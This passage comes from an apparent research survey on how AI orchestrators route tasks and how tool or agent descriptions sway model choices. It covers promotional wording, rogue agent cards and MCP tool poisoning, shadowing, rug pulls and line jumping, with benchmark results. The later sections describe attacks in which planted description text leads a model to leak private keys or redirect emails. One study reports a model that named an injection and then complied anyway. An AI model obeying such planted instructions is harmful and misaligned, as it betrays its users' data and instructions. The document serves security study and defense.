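$R_{\text{src}}$, which has more weight, measures whether the choice fits the query's subject, and $R_{\text{con}}$ measures the relevance and trustworthiness of what the agent found. In one example, the query was for structural analysis of a protein in a public database. Two general models, Amazon Nova Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, chose the genomics agent, presumably because of the word "protein". The trained router chose the academic agent, which covers the relevant literature.

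The trained router's average NDCG for the top ten results was 0.771, compared with 0.594 for Nova Lite and 0.552 for Haiku. It took an average of 0.12 seconds per choice, compared with 0.68 for Nova Lite and 2.46 for Haiku. The router is clearly faster, but the quality scores are harder to interpret because Kondapalli and colleagues compare each list of results with the best order of that same list. Ten equally mediocre results would therefore score a perfect 1. Any list with at least one relevant result would score at least 0.29, and a list with none would score zero.

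The median scores were all above 0.92, so the gap in the averages probably comes mostly from queries where the general models' choices returned nothing relevant. Avoiding those failures is valuable, but the scores do not show that the trained router usually found better material. On queries that the router redirected from specialist to general agents, it scored 0.918 and Nova Lite scored 0.539. The results table suggests that the router's own decisions determined which queries were included, which would bias the comparison in its favour.

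It is also unclear how much the reinforcement learning contributed, because the paper doesn't report the router's NDCG before that stage. The router can choose only among its 11 agents, and Kondapalli and colleagues leave to future work how to add new ones without retraining it.

### Mistakes in the handoff

Even after choosing the right agents, an orchestrator can give them the wrong instructions. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 110 scenarios. Each has two to six roles, such as a programmer and a reviewer, and 7 to 13 pieces of information in random order. The orchestrator must give each role exactly the pieces it needs. One piece is a distractor, typically advice on writing prompts, that may look useful to the orchestrator but helps none of the sub-agents.

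Each scenario has two versions. In one, the model lists the pieces for each role, and in the other, it writes the instructions. A program checks the instructions for distinctive words and phrases from each piece. The model passes a scenario only if every role receives all the pieces it needs and no others.

The 33 models passed 17.2% of the time on average. GPT-5.5 was far ahead at 62.0%, while two newer GPT-5.6 models scored 42.7% and 35.7%. Sun and colleagues report an average leakage rate of 217.9%, or about 2.2 unneeded pieces per scenario, counting a piece once for each role that received it. The table shows the results of four models when they only had to list the pieces.

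| Model | Scenarios passed | Leaks per 100 scenarios | Leaks of the distractor per 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55.5% | 49.1 | 2.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38.6% | 39.5 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.3% | 88.2 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0% | 24.5 | 24.1 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked the least of these four but also passed the fewest scenarios, so most of its failures must have involved missing information. Nearly all the leaks from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 were of the distractor. GPT-5.5 almost never leaked the distractor, but it gave roles information meant for others about once every two scenarios.

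In some of the errors, instructions went to the wrong role. In one design, a planning team writes a plan file and a programming team writes a solution file. The instructions for the two files are nearly the same apart from the file names. Across 27 models, these two instructions leaked to a role that should not have them at rates of 24% and 27%. If the planners receive the instruction to write the solution, each agent may follow its instructions perfectly and still produce the wrong file.

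Models also left out background that several roles needed, omitting it for 12% to 39% of the roles that do the work and 17% to 45% of the reviewers, depending on the design. Without it, a reviewer can check whether an answer is tidy but may not be able to tell whether it answers the right question.

Leaks can also do harm. A programmer who receives the reviewer's private tests can write code that passes them without solving the problem. Other mistakes have made instructions useless. For example, one model put the instruction to read a file inside that file.

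PerspectiveGap's pass rate is strict because one harmless extra sentence fails a scenario, and the scoring program can penalize a good paraphrase. The researchers decided which role needs what. They did not run the sub-agents, so a failed scenario does not necessarily mean the task would have failed.

### One misroute from request to answer

Trombino and colleagues give an example of a request that is easy to misroute: "My badge doesn't work anymore, what should I do?" The office management agent's description covers desks, meeting rooms and office spaces, and the tech support agent's covers computer malfunctions and company systems. Neither mentions badges, which office management handles in many companies. "Doesn't work" sounds like a technical fault, so the orchestrator may well choose tech support.

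Suppose the employee had written, "I have a client meeting in the office on Friday. Please book a room. Also, my badge doesn't work anymore." The orchestrator sends the room booking to office management and a short task to tech support: "Fix the user's badge, which has stopped working."

Tech support has tools for user accounts but none for doors. It takes "badge" to mean the employee's digital identity, resets the login and reports that the badge has been reset. The orchestrator checks that this report matches the task it assigned, then tells the employee that the room is booked and the badge is fixed. On Friday, the employee cannot get into the building and may have trouble logging in too.

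Tech support had little reason to reject the task, because its instructions are to solve malfunctions and the handoff, the only sentence it saw, described one. The handoff left out the office visit, which would have suggested a door badge. Tech support also had no access to the office management agent's card, which might have prompted it to ask whether the task belonged to that agent.

The orchestrator had the full request, but it checked the report against its own mistaken version of the task. A separate reviewer would help only if it received the original request, and even then it might accept the mistake. Reid and colleagues call this conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of evaluating them independently. They also warn that agents built on similar models can share weaknesses, so a reviewer might misread "badge" in the same way.

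The document checks could have prevented this misroute, since office management would probably have found a badge policy in its files. But the checks run only when the orchestrator has low confidence in its choice. If it wrongly picks tech support with high confidence, the request goes straight there. Trombino and colleagues' algorithm also caches the choice, so the next employee with a broken badge could reach the wrong agent even faster.

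### Finding the first wrong decision

When someone notices a bad result, they next have to find where it began. MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, sorts the failures of multi-agent systems into types. According to Sun and colleagues, one recurring source of breakdowns in MAST is misalignment between agents, including role confusion and incomplete delegation. Both could describe the badge example, in which the wrong agent received an incomplete task.

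MAST's labels apply to a whole run, so they show which types of error occurred but not where. *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) used 393 of MAST's runs. On average, each run contained about four of the 13 possible error types (30.5%). An investigator therefore usually has to work out which error came first and whether it caused the others.

EDGE helps a language model do this by giving it a map of which errors tend to lead to which. The map links error $A$ to error $B$ if $A$ usually comes first and $B$ is more common in runs that contain $A$. The strength of the link is

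$$w(A, B) = \sqrt{\mathrm{Prec}(A, B)\,\bigl[P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \text{not } A)\bigr]}$$

where $\mathrm{Prec}(A, B)$ is the share of runs containing both errors in which $A$ came first, leaving out ties. Such a link could still be a coincidence. Hou and colleagues therefore tested selected links by having a model repair error $A$ in a recorded run and generate the later reasoning again. If $B$ then tended to disappear, they treated the link as causal. In the MAST runs, for example, repairing a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action reduced the number of runs that ended too early.

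To diagnose a new run, the model first lists the errors it finds, then looks again for errors that, according to the map, are likely to follow from them. Hou and colleagues tested this on TRAIL, a benchmark in which people have marked the type and position of each error. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest scores for finding error types.

| Tasks | Method | Error types (F1) | Positions right | Type and position both right |
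|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | Model alone | 33.5% | 35.7% | 13.7% |
| General assistant | With EDGE | 42.1% | 30.2% | 15.3% |
| Software repair | Model alone | 26.7% | 6.4% | 1.4% |
| Software repair | With EDGE | 39.0% | 16.6% | 2.0% |

EDGE made the model better at naming errors, especially planning and coordination errors, the group closest to routing. On the general assistant tasks, the model found 51% of these errors with EDGE and 27% without it. But it still rarely matched an error to the right place, particularly in the long software runs, so its diagnosis was a reasonable guide only to the kind of error. The main results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

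EDGE's test for causes is also poorly suited to misrouting. It keeps all tool results as they were in the original run, so it measures only how an error spreads through the agents' reasoning. Sending the badge request to office management would have changed those results, because a different agent would have used different tools. To confirm a suspected misroute, an investigator would have to restart the run at the routing decision, send the task to the other agent and let everything after that point change. Hou and colleagues leave this to future work because it would require rerunning multi-agent systems on a large scale.

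## How a description's wording attracts calls

A provider can get more calls for a tool by rewriting only its description. A boast like the general assistant's in the office example contains no hidden command, so a security check would have no obvious reason to reject it. Several research groups have measured the effect of such wording by having models choose between tools that do the same job.

### The order of identical tools

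Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known of these experiments at the University of Maryland. They gave a model a request and two functionally identical tools, edited one tool's description, and counted how often the model used each tool correctly. They tested each pair in both orders so that neither tool benefited from its place in the list. Their paper, *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, came out at a conference in November 2025 as *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*.

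Testing both orders was essential because the order itself affected which tool the model used. With identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 used the first tool correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%.

*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) found an effect of similar size in two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, which sent about 86% of their calls to the first tool when the listings were identical. In a smaller exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite preference, choosing the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time.

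Order mattered less when the listings differed in a way relevant to the request. GPT-5.4-nano's gap between the tools listed first and second was 72 percentage points with identical listings and 47 with equivalent listings in different words. The gap was zero when only one tool covered the region or language the request needed.

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, studied the same problem with real tools. They collected ten groups of five interchangeable APIs from RapidAPI, a marketplace, and wrote 100 requests for each group. Seven models answered every request five times, with the list rotated so that each API came first once. If $P_i$ is the share of calls that went to API $i$ and $K$ is the number of APIs, the bias is

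$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{K}\right|$$

Bias among the APIs is the share of calls that would have to move for every API to receive the same number. With five APIs, it ranges from 0 to 0.8. The average across the groups was between 0.25 and 0.37, depending on the model. Position bias, calculated the same way for places in the list, was 0.17 for Qwen3 235B and 0.50 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, with the other models in between. It was usually high where a model had no strong favourite among the APIs, which fits Wang's result.

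### Which kinds of wording work

The most effective single addition that Faghih and colleagues report was a claim that the tool was superior, combined with a request to prioritize it. With this addition, models used the edited tool more than seven times as often as the original, counting only correct calls. The researchers also tested claims that a tool was maintained or popular, changes in description length, and usage examples. A combination that included maintenance claims and usage examples raised the ratio above ten for both GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, and the largest shift was more than elevenfold. In further tests on ten models, some of these patterns held and others varied by model.

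The sevenfold figure combines the effect of praise with that of a request for priority. Such a request is close to an instruction, and a model trained to follow instructions may have complied with it. Wang's experiment separates the two effects better because its praise contained no numbers, units or words about capabilities. The model had to call one of two tools, and Wang fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. The table shows how much each addition raised a tool's share of calls, in percentage points.

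| Addition to the description | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Superlatives | +31 | +39 |
| Claims of popularity | +18 | +16 |
| Endorsements | +7 | +24 |
| Promises of a good outcome | +6 | +4 |
| All four kinds of praise | +44 | +43 |
| A checkable specification | +28 | +40 |

The tool's share rose from 53% to 96% for GPT-5.4-nano and from 47% to 90% for GPT-5.4-mini when its description included all four kinds of praise. The final shares are ratios of about 24 to 1 and 9 to 1, so the Maryland result holds for these 2026 models even without a request for priority.

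Wang kept some types of application aside until the analysis was final. The combined effect also appeared in these, at 35 points for GPT-5.4-nano and 31 for GPT-5.4-mini. No single kind of praise had a statistically significant effect there, though the test could have missed effects smaller than about 16 points. All these figures are provisional until independent raters have checked that the praise contains no factual claims.

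There is less evidence on larger models. In Wang's exploratory tests, all five models chose a tool with a sales-heavy description more often than one with a neutral description. DeepSeek-V3 chose the sales-heavy tool 95% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only 68% of the time, and its choices hardly changed in response to any single kind of praise. The sales text was also longer and included some words about capabilities. Stronger models may be harder to sway, but the tests did not include the leading models of late 2026.

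Blankenstein and colleagues, by contrast, found that promotional wording had little consistent influence on which APIs the models chose. The best predictor was how closely the description's meaning matched the request. However, they compared the existing descriptions of 50 APIs, which differed in many ways at once, and those differences could easily have hidden an effect of praise. Wang's experiment is therefore a better test of whether praise can change a choice. Blankenstein's marketplace data are more useful for comparing existing tools, where a close match with the request seems to matter more than praise.

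Blankenstein and colleagues also swapped the descriptions of the most and least popular APIs in each group. On average, this moved about a third of Gemini 2.5 Flash's calls to a different API. Training data also affected which API a model chose. When they trained Qwen3-8B further on text full of one API's details, that API's share of calls rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. Training data may therefore give an established provider an advantage that nobody could detect by reading the catalogue.

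### When the preferred tool is worse

If two tools are equally good, the user loses nothing when the model picks the one with the more flattering description, but the other tool's provider may lose a lot of money because many marketplaces charge for each request. Blankenstein and colleagues found that five of their seven models mostly favoured the same APIs, so the same providers could lose out whichever model a customer uses. They also warn that a biased model could keep choosing a slow or unreliable service, but they did not measure this.

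Wang tested whether praise could draw calls to a tool that could not do the job. GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini never chose the tool when it lacked the necessary region or language, even when it was praised. But when the tool's numeric limit was too small for the request, praise raised GPT-5.4-nano's choice of the inadequate tool from 16% to 51%, and GPT-5.4-mini's from 0% to 21%. The table gives GPT-5.4-nano's results by task, including two from the applications that Wang had kept aside.

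| The task needs | Inadequate tool's limit | Adequate tool's limit | Inadequate tool chosen, no praise | Inadequate tool chosen, with praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 300 MB file | 5 MB | 2 GB | 50% | 80% |
| 15 web sources | 5 | 20 | 8% | 68% |
| A five-minute program run | 10 seconds | 30 minutes | 8% | 50% |
| 40 meeting attendees | 5 | 100 | 5% | 35% |
| 120 email recipients | 3 | 500 | 0% | 20% |
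| 250,000 rows of data | 1,000 | 10 million | 3% | 13% |

The model did worst when it had to compare different units or when the shortfall was fairly small. Six tasks are too few to establish the cause, and Wang separated the numeric limits from the others only after seeing the data. GPT-5.4-mini was more reliable. It attempted four of the tasks in the table and failed only on the web search, where it chose the inadequate tool 43% of the time.

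Some of these mistakes would be obvious to the user, since a tool that accepts three recipients would probably reject a list of 120. The web search mistake is more troubling because a tool that returns five sources instead of fifteen produces no error, and the user may never learn that the answer rests on a third of the evidence they wanted.

Praise raised how often models chose a tool that demanded unnecessary access to data by at most three points. The effect may be larger in real use, because the test requests stated that the task needed no personal data, which few users would think to mention. The tests of worse tools did not cover price, so they don't show whether praise would lead a model to choose a more expensive tool.

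### Agent cards that claim too much

An orchestrator choosing among agents has the same weakness, and it usually has less information about an agent than about a tool. LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle* describes a 2025 demonstration of this weakness by SpiderLabs, a security research team, using four dummy agents on one computer. One agent repeated the user's text, one reported the weather and one converted currencies. The fourth was a rogue agent whose card described it as able to do everything well. The orchestrator was a language model instructed to pick the most appropriate agent from the cards.

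The tester asked for the value of one British pound in US dollars, and the orchestrator chose the rogue agent. In its written reasoning, the orchestrator identified the currency converter as the most appropriate agent but gave more weight to the rogue agent's supposed versatility and priority.

The demonstration reported a single query to an unnamed model, and the agents returned fixed responses. It also assumed that the attacker already controlled an agent on the orchestrator's list, perhaps through a flaw in its operating system. An attacker in that position who attracts every task can read data meant for other agents and return false answers, such as a slightly wrong exchange rate. Exaggeration alone may not have attracted the query, because the rogue agent's card also included an explicit request to be chosen for all tasks. The card, like the strongest single edit in the Maryland study,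 combined a boast with something close to an instruction.

*Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes* (2026) describes a similar effect in systems with a central planner. The planner assigns too many subtasks to an agent whose description overstates its breadth or reliability.

Agent cards with exaggerated descriptions already exist, though they seem to be rare. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, checked 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid agent cards. Two reviewers classed 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency analysis agent, and its marketing text included an instruction to readers to make that agent their top recommendation. Cards could be classed as suspicious for faults other than exaggeration, so the number of exaggerated cards is unknown. The survey also did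 not test whether any of the cards would sway an orchestrator.

### Whether accurate persuasion is a problem

A developer might reply that descriptions are supposed to influence the choice, and that a good tool deserves a persuasive one. The rewritten country-list descriptions earlier in this report worked this way. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides further support. The study compared tool descriptions from 10,831 MCP servers with the underlying code and found thousands of errors, including 3,449 cases in which the description gave a parameter the wrong meaning. When GPT-4o-mini was then offered five servers that did the same job, it chose the one whose description met the study's standard for accuracy, clarity, completeness and brevity 72% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

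Providers therefore have a good reason to write better descriptions, and users benefit when a clear description leads to a better match. But GPT-4o-mini was given only the text, not the code, so it could not check whether a description was accurate. It must have responded to features such as precise detail, which a dishonest provider can imitate. Because all five servers did the same job, the better description attracted calls without improving the result.

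In the advertising experiment, facts had no clear advantage over praise with the models that Wang tested. A checkable specification attracted about as many calls as a single superlative, and with GPT-5.4-nano it had considerably less effect than all four kinds of praise combined. In an exploratory test, adding invented statistics and endorsements to existing praise changed the tool's share by only two points. An honest provider can still win calls when a fact determines which tool suits the request, such as the region a weather service covers.

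This gives every provider an incentive to boast. Suppose two equally good tools compete and praise multiplies a tool's odds of being chosen by $\kappa$. A provider that praises its tool while its rival does not will see its share of calls rise from one half to $\kappa/(\kappa+1)$. As a fraction of the original half, the gain is

$$\frac{\kappa/(\kappa+1) - 1/2}{1/2} = \frac{\kappa - 1}{\kappa + 1}$$

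The gain is the same if the rival already uses praise, because the provider's share of calls then rises from $1/(\kappa+1)$ to one half. Wang estimates $\kappa$ at about 23 for GPT-5.4-nano and 10 for GPT-5.4-mini, which gives gains of 92% and 82% of an even share. Adding praise is therefore worthwhile unless it costs nearly as much as an even share of the traffic is worth, and a few extra sentences cost almost nothing. If both providers add praise, each still gets half the calls but the descriptions are less informative, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

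### Alternatives to trusting the description

One remedy is for the catalogue's operator to remove the praise before the model sees it. Wang tested this on the tasks with numeric limits, using descriptions in ordinary prose and descriptions that listed each tool's limits in separate labelled fields. These are the shares of GPT-5.4-nano's choices that went to the tool that could do the job.

| Format | With praise for the inadequate tool | Without praise |
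|---|---|---|
| Prose | 49% | 84% |
| Labelled fields | 75% | 88% |

Most of the improvement came from removing praise from the prose, and the fields helped mainly when praise was still there. Without praise, GPT-5.4-mini always chose correctly in either format. Neutral descriptions therefore look more important than a new format, although fields would make it easier for an operator to check each claim. The experiment did not cover how an operator would verify the fields, and a false number in a field could be as misleading as praise. Wang also recommends randomizing the order of tools, which would spread the advantage of position evenly but would not improve any single choice.

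Warning the model was much less effective. In exploratory tests, a sentence about commercial partners in its instructions reduced the preference for sales-heavy tools only in Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 12 points. A "Sponsored" label worked better, reducing the preference by 26 to 34 points in four of five models, but someone has to know which listings to label.

Another model could screen descriptions for exaggeration. When Guirao Aguilera and colleagues added exaggerated or biased claims to 60 real agent cards, GPT-5.5 detected all of them, Claude Opus 4.8 detected 75% and Phi-4, a small open model, detected 17%. Claude Opus 4.8 also raised false alarms on about a quarter of the benign cards in the survey, compared with 5% for GPT-5.5. A digital signature would not catch exaggeration, because it can confirm only who published a card.

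Blankenstein and colleagues suggest having a small model, Qwen3-14B, pick out all the tools that can handle a request, then having a program select one of them at random. More than 99% of the tools that passed this filter were suitable, and the filter kept 89% of all the suitable tools. The method made GPT-4.1 mini's choices much more even. It is sensible for interchangeable tools, but it gives a slow service the same chance as a fast one. The filter also relies on the providers' own descriptions, so a tool with a false claim about what it can do might still get through.

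When quality differs, measured performance would be a better basis for choosing than a description's wording. Trial runs can provide this evidence, though in AgentSearchBench they barely improved the ranking of agents. Faghih and colleagues propose a shared record of how tools have behaved, which would spare each user from running trials. They have not tested it, and its usefulness would depend largely on what the record contains.

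A simple count of past calls could make the problem worse, because tools chosen for their list position or for praise in their descriptions would look popular. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) gives a reason to expect this, reporting that when agents could see how often others had recommended each title on a list, every model departed from the choices it made independently, and the outcome became less predictable. A record of completed tasks would be more useful, but only if someone checks the results, since an unsuitable tool can report success.

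## Malicious instructions in tool descriptions

A provider who boasts in a tool's description wants more calls. An attacker can use the description for tool poisoning, planting instructions that direct the model to, for example, copy a private file to an outside server. Invariant Labs, which develops security software for agents, named the attack in its *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025).

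Users rarely see malicious instructions in a tool's description because many applications show only the tool's name or a short summary. The model reads the full description and cannot reliably tell whose instructions to obey. This attack, called tool poisoning, is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read.

MCP did not create this weakness. Willison (2025) points out in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* that an assistant that reads a user's incoming messages could also follow instructions in them. But a message reaches the model only when the assistant opens it, while a tool description is often in the context for every request.

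Invariant Labs demonstrated the problem on Cursor, a programming assistant, by connecting it to a server that offered an addition tool whose description contained malicious instructions. When the user asked to add two numbers, the model read a settings file and a private login key and sent their contents to the server. Cursor asked the user to confirm the tool call, but the confirmation window did not show the key. The demonstration showed that the attack was possible but did not measure how often it would work.

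### Poisoning, shadowing and rug pulls

Invariant Labs also described two related problems, shadowing and rug pulls. Suppose the company in the office example adds a translation tool from an outside supplier.

| Term | What the attacker does | In the office example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | Places malicious instructions in a tool's description or other metadata | The translation tool's description directs the model to private files |
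| Shadowing | Uses one tool's name or description to change how the model uses another tool | The translation tool's description changes who receives messages from `send_email` |
| Rug pull | Changes a tool's definition for the worse after a user has approved it | The translation tool is harmless when the company approves it, and its description changes a month later |

A single attack can fit all three terms, because poisoning refers to where the instructions are, shadowing to which tool they affect, and a rug pull to when they arrive.

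Shadowing can also work through a name alone. According to the US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), some orchestrators look up tool names in public registries as well as in local software. If an attacker's tool has the same name as a trusted tool, the orchestrator may load the attacker's tool instead.

Rug pulls are possible because the server supplies the descriptions and can change them at any time. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a server that supports change notices should send one when its tool list changes, but an attacker's server can omit it. The NSA warns that changes to an already trusted server often need no new approval and that users often don't know about them.

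Microsoft illustrates this with a finance team that approves an outside server for checking invoices. A later update changes the tool's description but not its name or summary. The agent then starts sending details of unpaid invoices to the server along with its normal calls. Nobody sees anything unusual, because the team has approved the tool and the agent has permission to read the invoices.

### Why a poisoned tool need not run

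MCP expects applications to get the user's consent before they call a tool. That would be a strong safeguard if a tool could do harm only when it ran, but a description can affect the model much earlier:

1. The poisoned description enters the model's context with all the others.
2. The user makes an unrelated request, such as to email a colleague.
3. The model follows the planted instruction and calls the trusted email tool with a different recipient.
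4. The email server carries out the call, which looks normal in the log.

Invariant Labs also tested this case by connecting Cursor to a trusted email server and to a malicious server with an arithmetic tool. The model sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had specified another recipient, and it did not need to call the arithmetic tool to do so.

The security company Trail of Bits calls this "line jumping". Its *Jumping the line* explains that the attack defeats two protections. Asking for consent before the malicious tool runs doesn't help if that tool never runs. Keeping servers separate doesn't help either, because the model reads text from one server and then acts through another. In security terms, the model is a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its own authority.

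The damage from a malicious tool description depends on what else the assistant can do. Model Context Protocol (2026) cites Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. A poisoned translation tool could do little harm in an assistant with no other tools, but a great deal in one with access to an email account and a document store, even with the same description and permissions.

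Shortlisting might reduce the exposure, because descriptions left out by the search never reach the model. None of the studies discussed here tested this.

### What users can see

If the model complies, the user may still be able to stop the call. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how much seven applications help the user, using four kinds of tool poisoning. Five did not check descriptions before passing them to the model. Some showed descriptions on a settings page during installation but not when a tool ran. Claude Desktop and Cline listed all the arguments of a call for approval, but users had to scroll sideways to read long values.

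People who approve tool calls all day also tend to stop reading them. Trail of Bits adds that users often turn to an assistant for tasks at the edge of their expertise, where they are least able to recognize a harmful command. An approval step is still useful for obvious actions, such as deleting a folder. It offers much less protection when the user expected the call and only one argument is wrong.

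### MCPTox

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was the first large measurement of how often models follow poisoned tool descriptions. The researchers used language models to help write 1,348 test cases based on 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. Each case pairs an ordinary request with a poisoned tool, which the researchers added to the real tools in the model's context. An attack succeeded if the model wrote a call to a real tool that would carry out the malicious action. The test ended at that point, so it did not establish whether the call would have caused harm.

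The benchmark covers 20 agents but only 16 models, because four Qwen3 models appear both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The average attack success rate was 36.5%. The highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini, and the lowest was 5.1%, for Qwen3-14B without reasoning.

Models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at below 3%. When an attack failed, it was usually because the model ignored the planted instruction and did what the user wanted. In 18.9% of the failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues counted these calls as failed attacks because they would be easier to notice, so their success rate excludes some cases in which the description changed the model's behaviour.

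The researchers conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they are better at following instructions. The clearest support comes from the Qwen3 models, whose attack success rates were 22 to 35 percentage points higher with reasoning than without. The evidence on size is mixed. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 was less vulnerable than the 8-billion version, and the 235-billion version was less vulnerable than the 32-billion. Some weak models may also have had low attack success rates because they could not carry out the attacker's instructions.

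### The Dynatrace study

In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) of the software company Dynatrace went further and executed the calls. They also examined whether frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents, offer any protection. They tested 12 configurations: 11 frameworks and, for comparison, a direct connection to OpenAI's programming interface. Testing each configuration with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios took 9,720 runs, which they carried out in July 2026.

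In each run, the agent had access to a legitimate server and a malicious one. The legitimate server offered five tools for reading, writing and listing files and for sending and fetching web data, while the malicious server offered the poisoned tools. The researchers planted a secret in a folder that the agent could read and set up a monitoring server to stand in for the attacker's website. They then gave the agent a harmless request and recorded every call.

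A run counted as vulnerable if the software dispatched a call that served the attack or if a request reached the monitoring server. A call that the model wrote but the software never dispatched did not count. After the exclusion of 237 runs with errors and 268 that a framework could not support, 9,215 runs remained, and the overall attack success rate was

$$\frac{\text{vulnerable}}{\text{vulnerable} + \text{resistant}} = \frac{2{,}113}{2{,}113 + 7{,}102} \approx 22.9\%$$

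The evidence of harm in those 2,113 runs varied considerably.

| Strongest evidence in the run | Runs | Share of 9,215 |
|---|---|---|
| The planted secret reached the monitoring server | 255 | 2.8% |
| A request reached the monitoring server without the secret | 487 | 5.3% |
| The software dispatched a call for the attacker, but nothing reached the monitoring server | 1,371 | 14.9% |
| None | 7,102 | 77.1% |

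Verified theft therefore occurred in about 2.8% of the scored runs. That figure probably underestimates how often a real attacker would have gained something. In 1,067 of the 1,371 runs in the third row, the model called a tool on the malicious server, which in this test only recorded the call and returned a dummy answer. A real attacker would have received whatever the model put in the arguments. Shaikh and Montaruli do not report how many of those calls contained the secret.

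The 22.9% may be somewhat too high. In another 290 runs, the agent read the planted file but sent nothing. It might occasionally have read the file for a reason unrelated to the attack, and the study had no runs without a poisoned tool for comparison.

The results are stable. A second full set of runs gave the same verdict in 93.5% of cases, and the overall rate differed by 0.1 points. The researchers also checked 1,259 transcripts by hand.

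### Differences between models

The model made far more difference than the framework. These are the results for nine of the 18 models.

| Model | Vulnerable runs | Scored runs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
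| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 235 | 533 | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

Refusals were no longer rare, at least for some models. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 runs and cited the poisoned description as the reason. However, in four of its ten vulnerable runs, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the call anyway.

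These results count against the idea that better models are generally more vulnerable. Anthropic's newer models did much better than its older ones, while Mistral's did worse, going from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3. Shaikh and Montaruli consider each company's safety training the most plausible explanation, though they did not test it. The scenarios also come from published techniques, so some models may have been trained on similar attacks.

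A model that is bad at using tools can have a low rate without recognizing the attack. Shaikh and Montaruli did not check whether each model could complete the ordinary tasks, so poor tool use could explain some of DeepSeek-R1's low rate. It is an unlikely explanation for Claude Opus 4.8's low rate, given that model's many explicit refusals.

The 0.4% rate for Claude Fable 5 is an average over 45 fixed scenarios. It is not the chance that an attack will succeed in practice, because a real attacker can adapt attacks to the target and needs only one that works. The rate is good evidence that Claude Fable 5 resists known attacks much better than Nova Pro does, but much weaker evidence about new attacks.

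### Why the two studies' rates differ

MCPTox's 72.8% is the result for its most vulnerable model, while the Dynatrace study's 22.9% is an average over all its models, so the drop from one to the other doesn't show progress. MCPTox's average was 36.5%, and the Dynatrace study's highest rate was 49.7%.

Comparing the two averages or the two maximums is fairer but still unsound, because the studies counted different things. MCPTox counted calls that the model wrote, whether or not they would have worked. The Dynatrace study counted only calls that the software dispatched, but it included calls to the malicious server's own tools, which MCPTox treated as failures. Without those 1,067 runs, the Dynatrace rate would fall from 22.9% to roughly 11%.

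The 2.8% rate for verified theft is even less comparable to MCPTox's measure. A case in MCPTox could succeed with a single call to read a private file, whereas verified theft required the agent to find the secret, send it and reach the monitoring server.

The models and attacks also differed. DeepSeek-R1 appears in both studies, with a rate of 70.9% in MCPTox and 3.6% in the Dynatrace study. The versions may have differed, but a gap that large suggests that the test strongly affects the result. Readers can reasonably use one study's rates to rank models on that study's attacks, but the rates do not give the probability that a particular company will lose data.

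### What the frameworks did

Shaikh and Montaruli read the frameworks' code and found that all of them passed tool descriptions to the model unchanged, without checking for malicious instructions. Nine of the 12 configurations had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and the three exceptions had other causes.

Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, because it does not load two tools with the same name. In 14 of the 45 scenarios, the malicious server reused the name of a legitimate tool, so Pydantic AI stopped with an error before the model saw anything. These errors account for 250 of its resistant runs. Without them, its rate would be 25% (123 of 492), about the same as the others.

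AG2's rate was only 4.6%, and none of its runs sent a request to the monitoring server. Its software rarely completed the outgoing calls the model wrote. Shaikh and Montaruli warn against treating AG2 as secure, since a different setup might send the same calls. At the other end, smolagents had a rate of 34.4%. It presents tools to the model as Python code, which may fall outside what the models' safety training covered.

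The frameworks might differ more in ordinary use than they do in these figures. For five of them, including LangChain and LlamaIndex, the researchers combined the two servers' tool lists themselves and kept the malicious definition whenever names clashed, because the frameworks' own connectors would have failed or dropped one of the tools. Either outcome could have blocked some attacks by accident, as happened in Pydantic AI.

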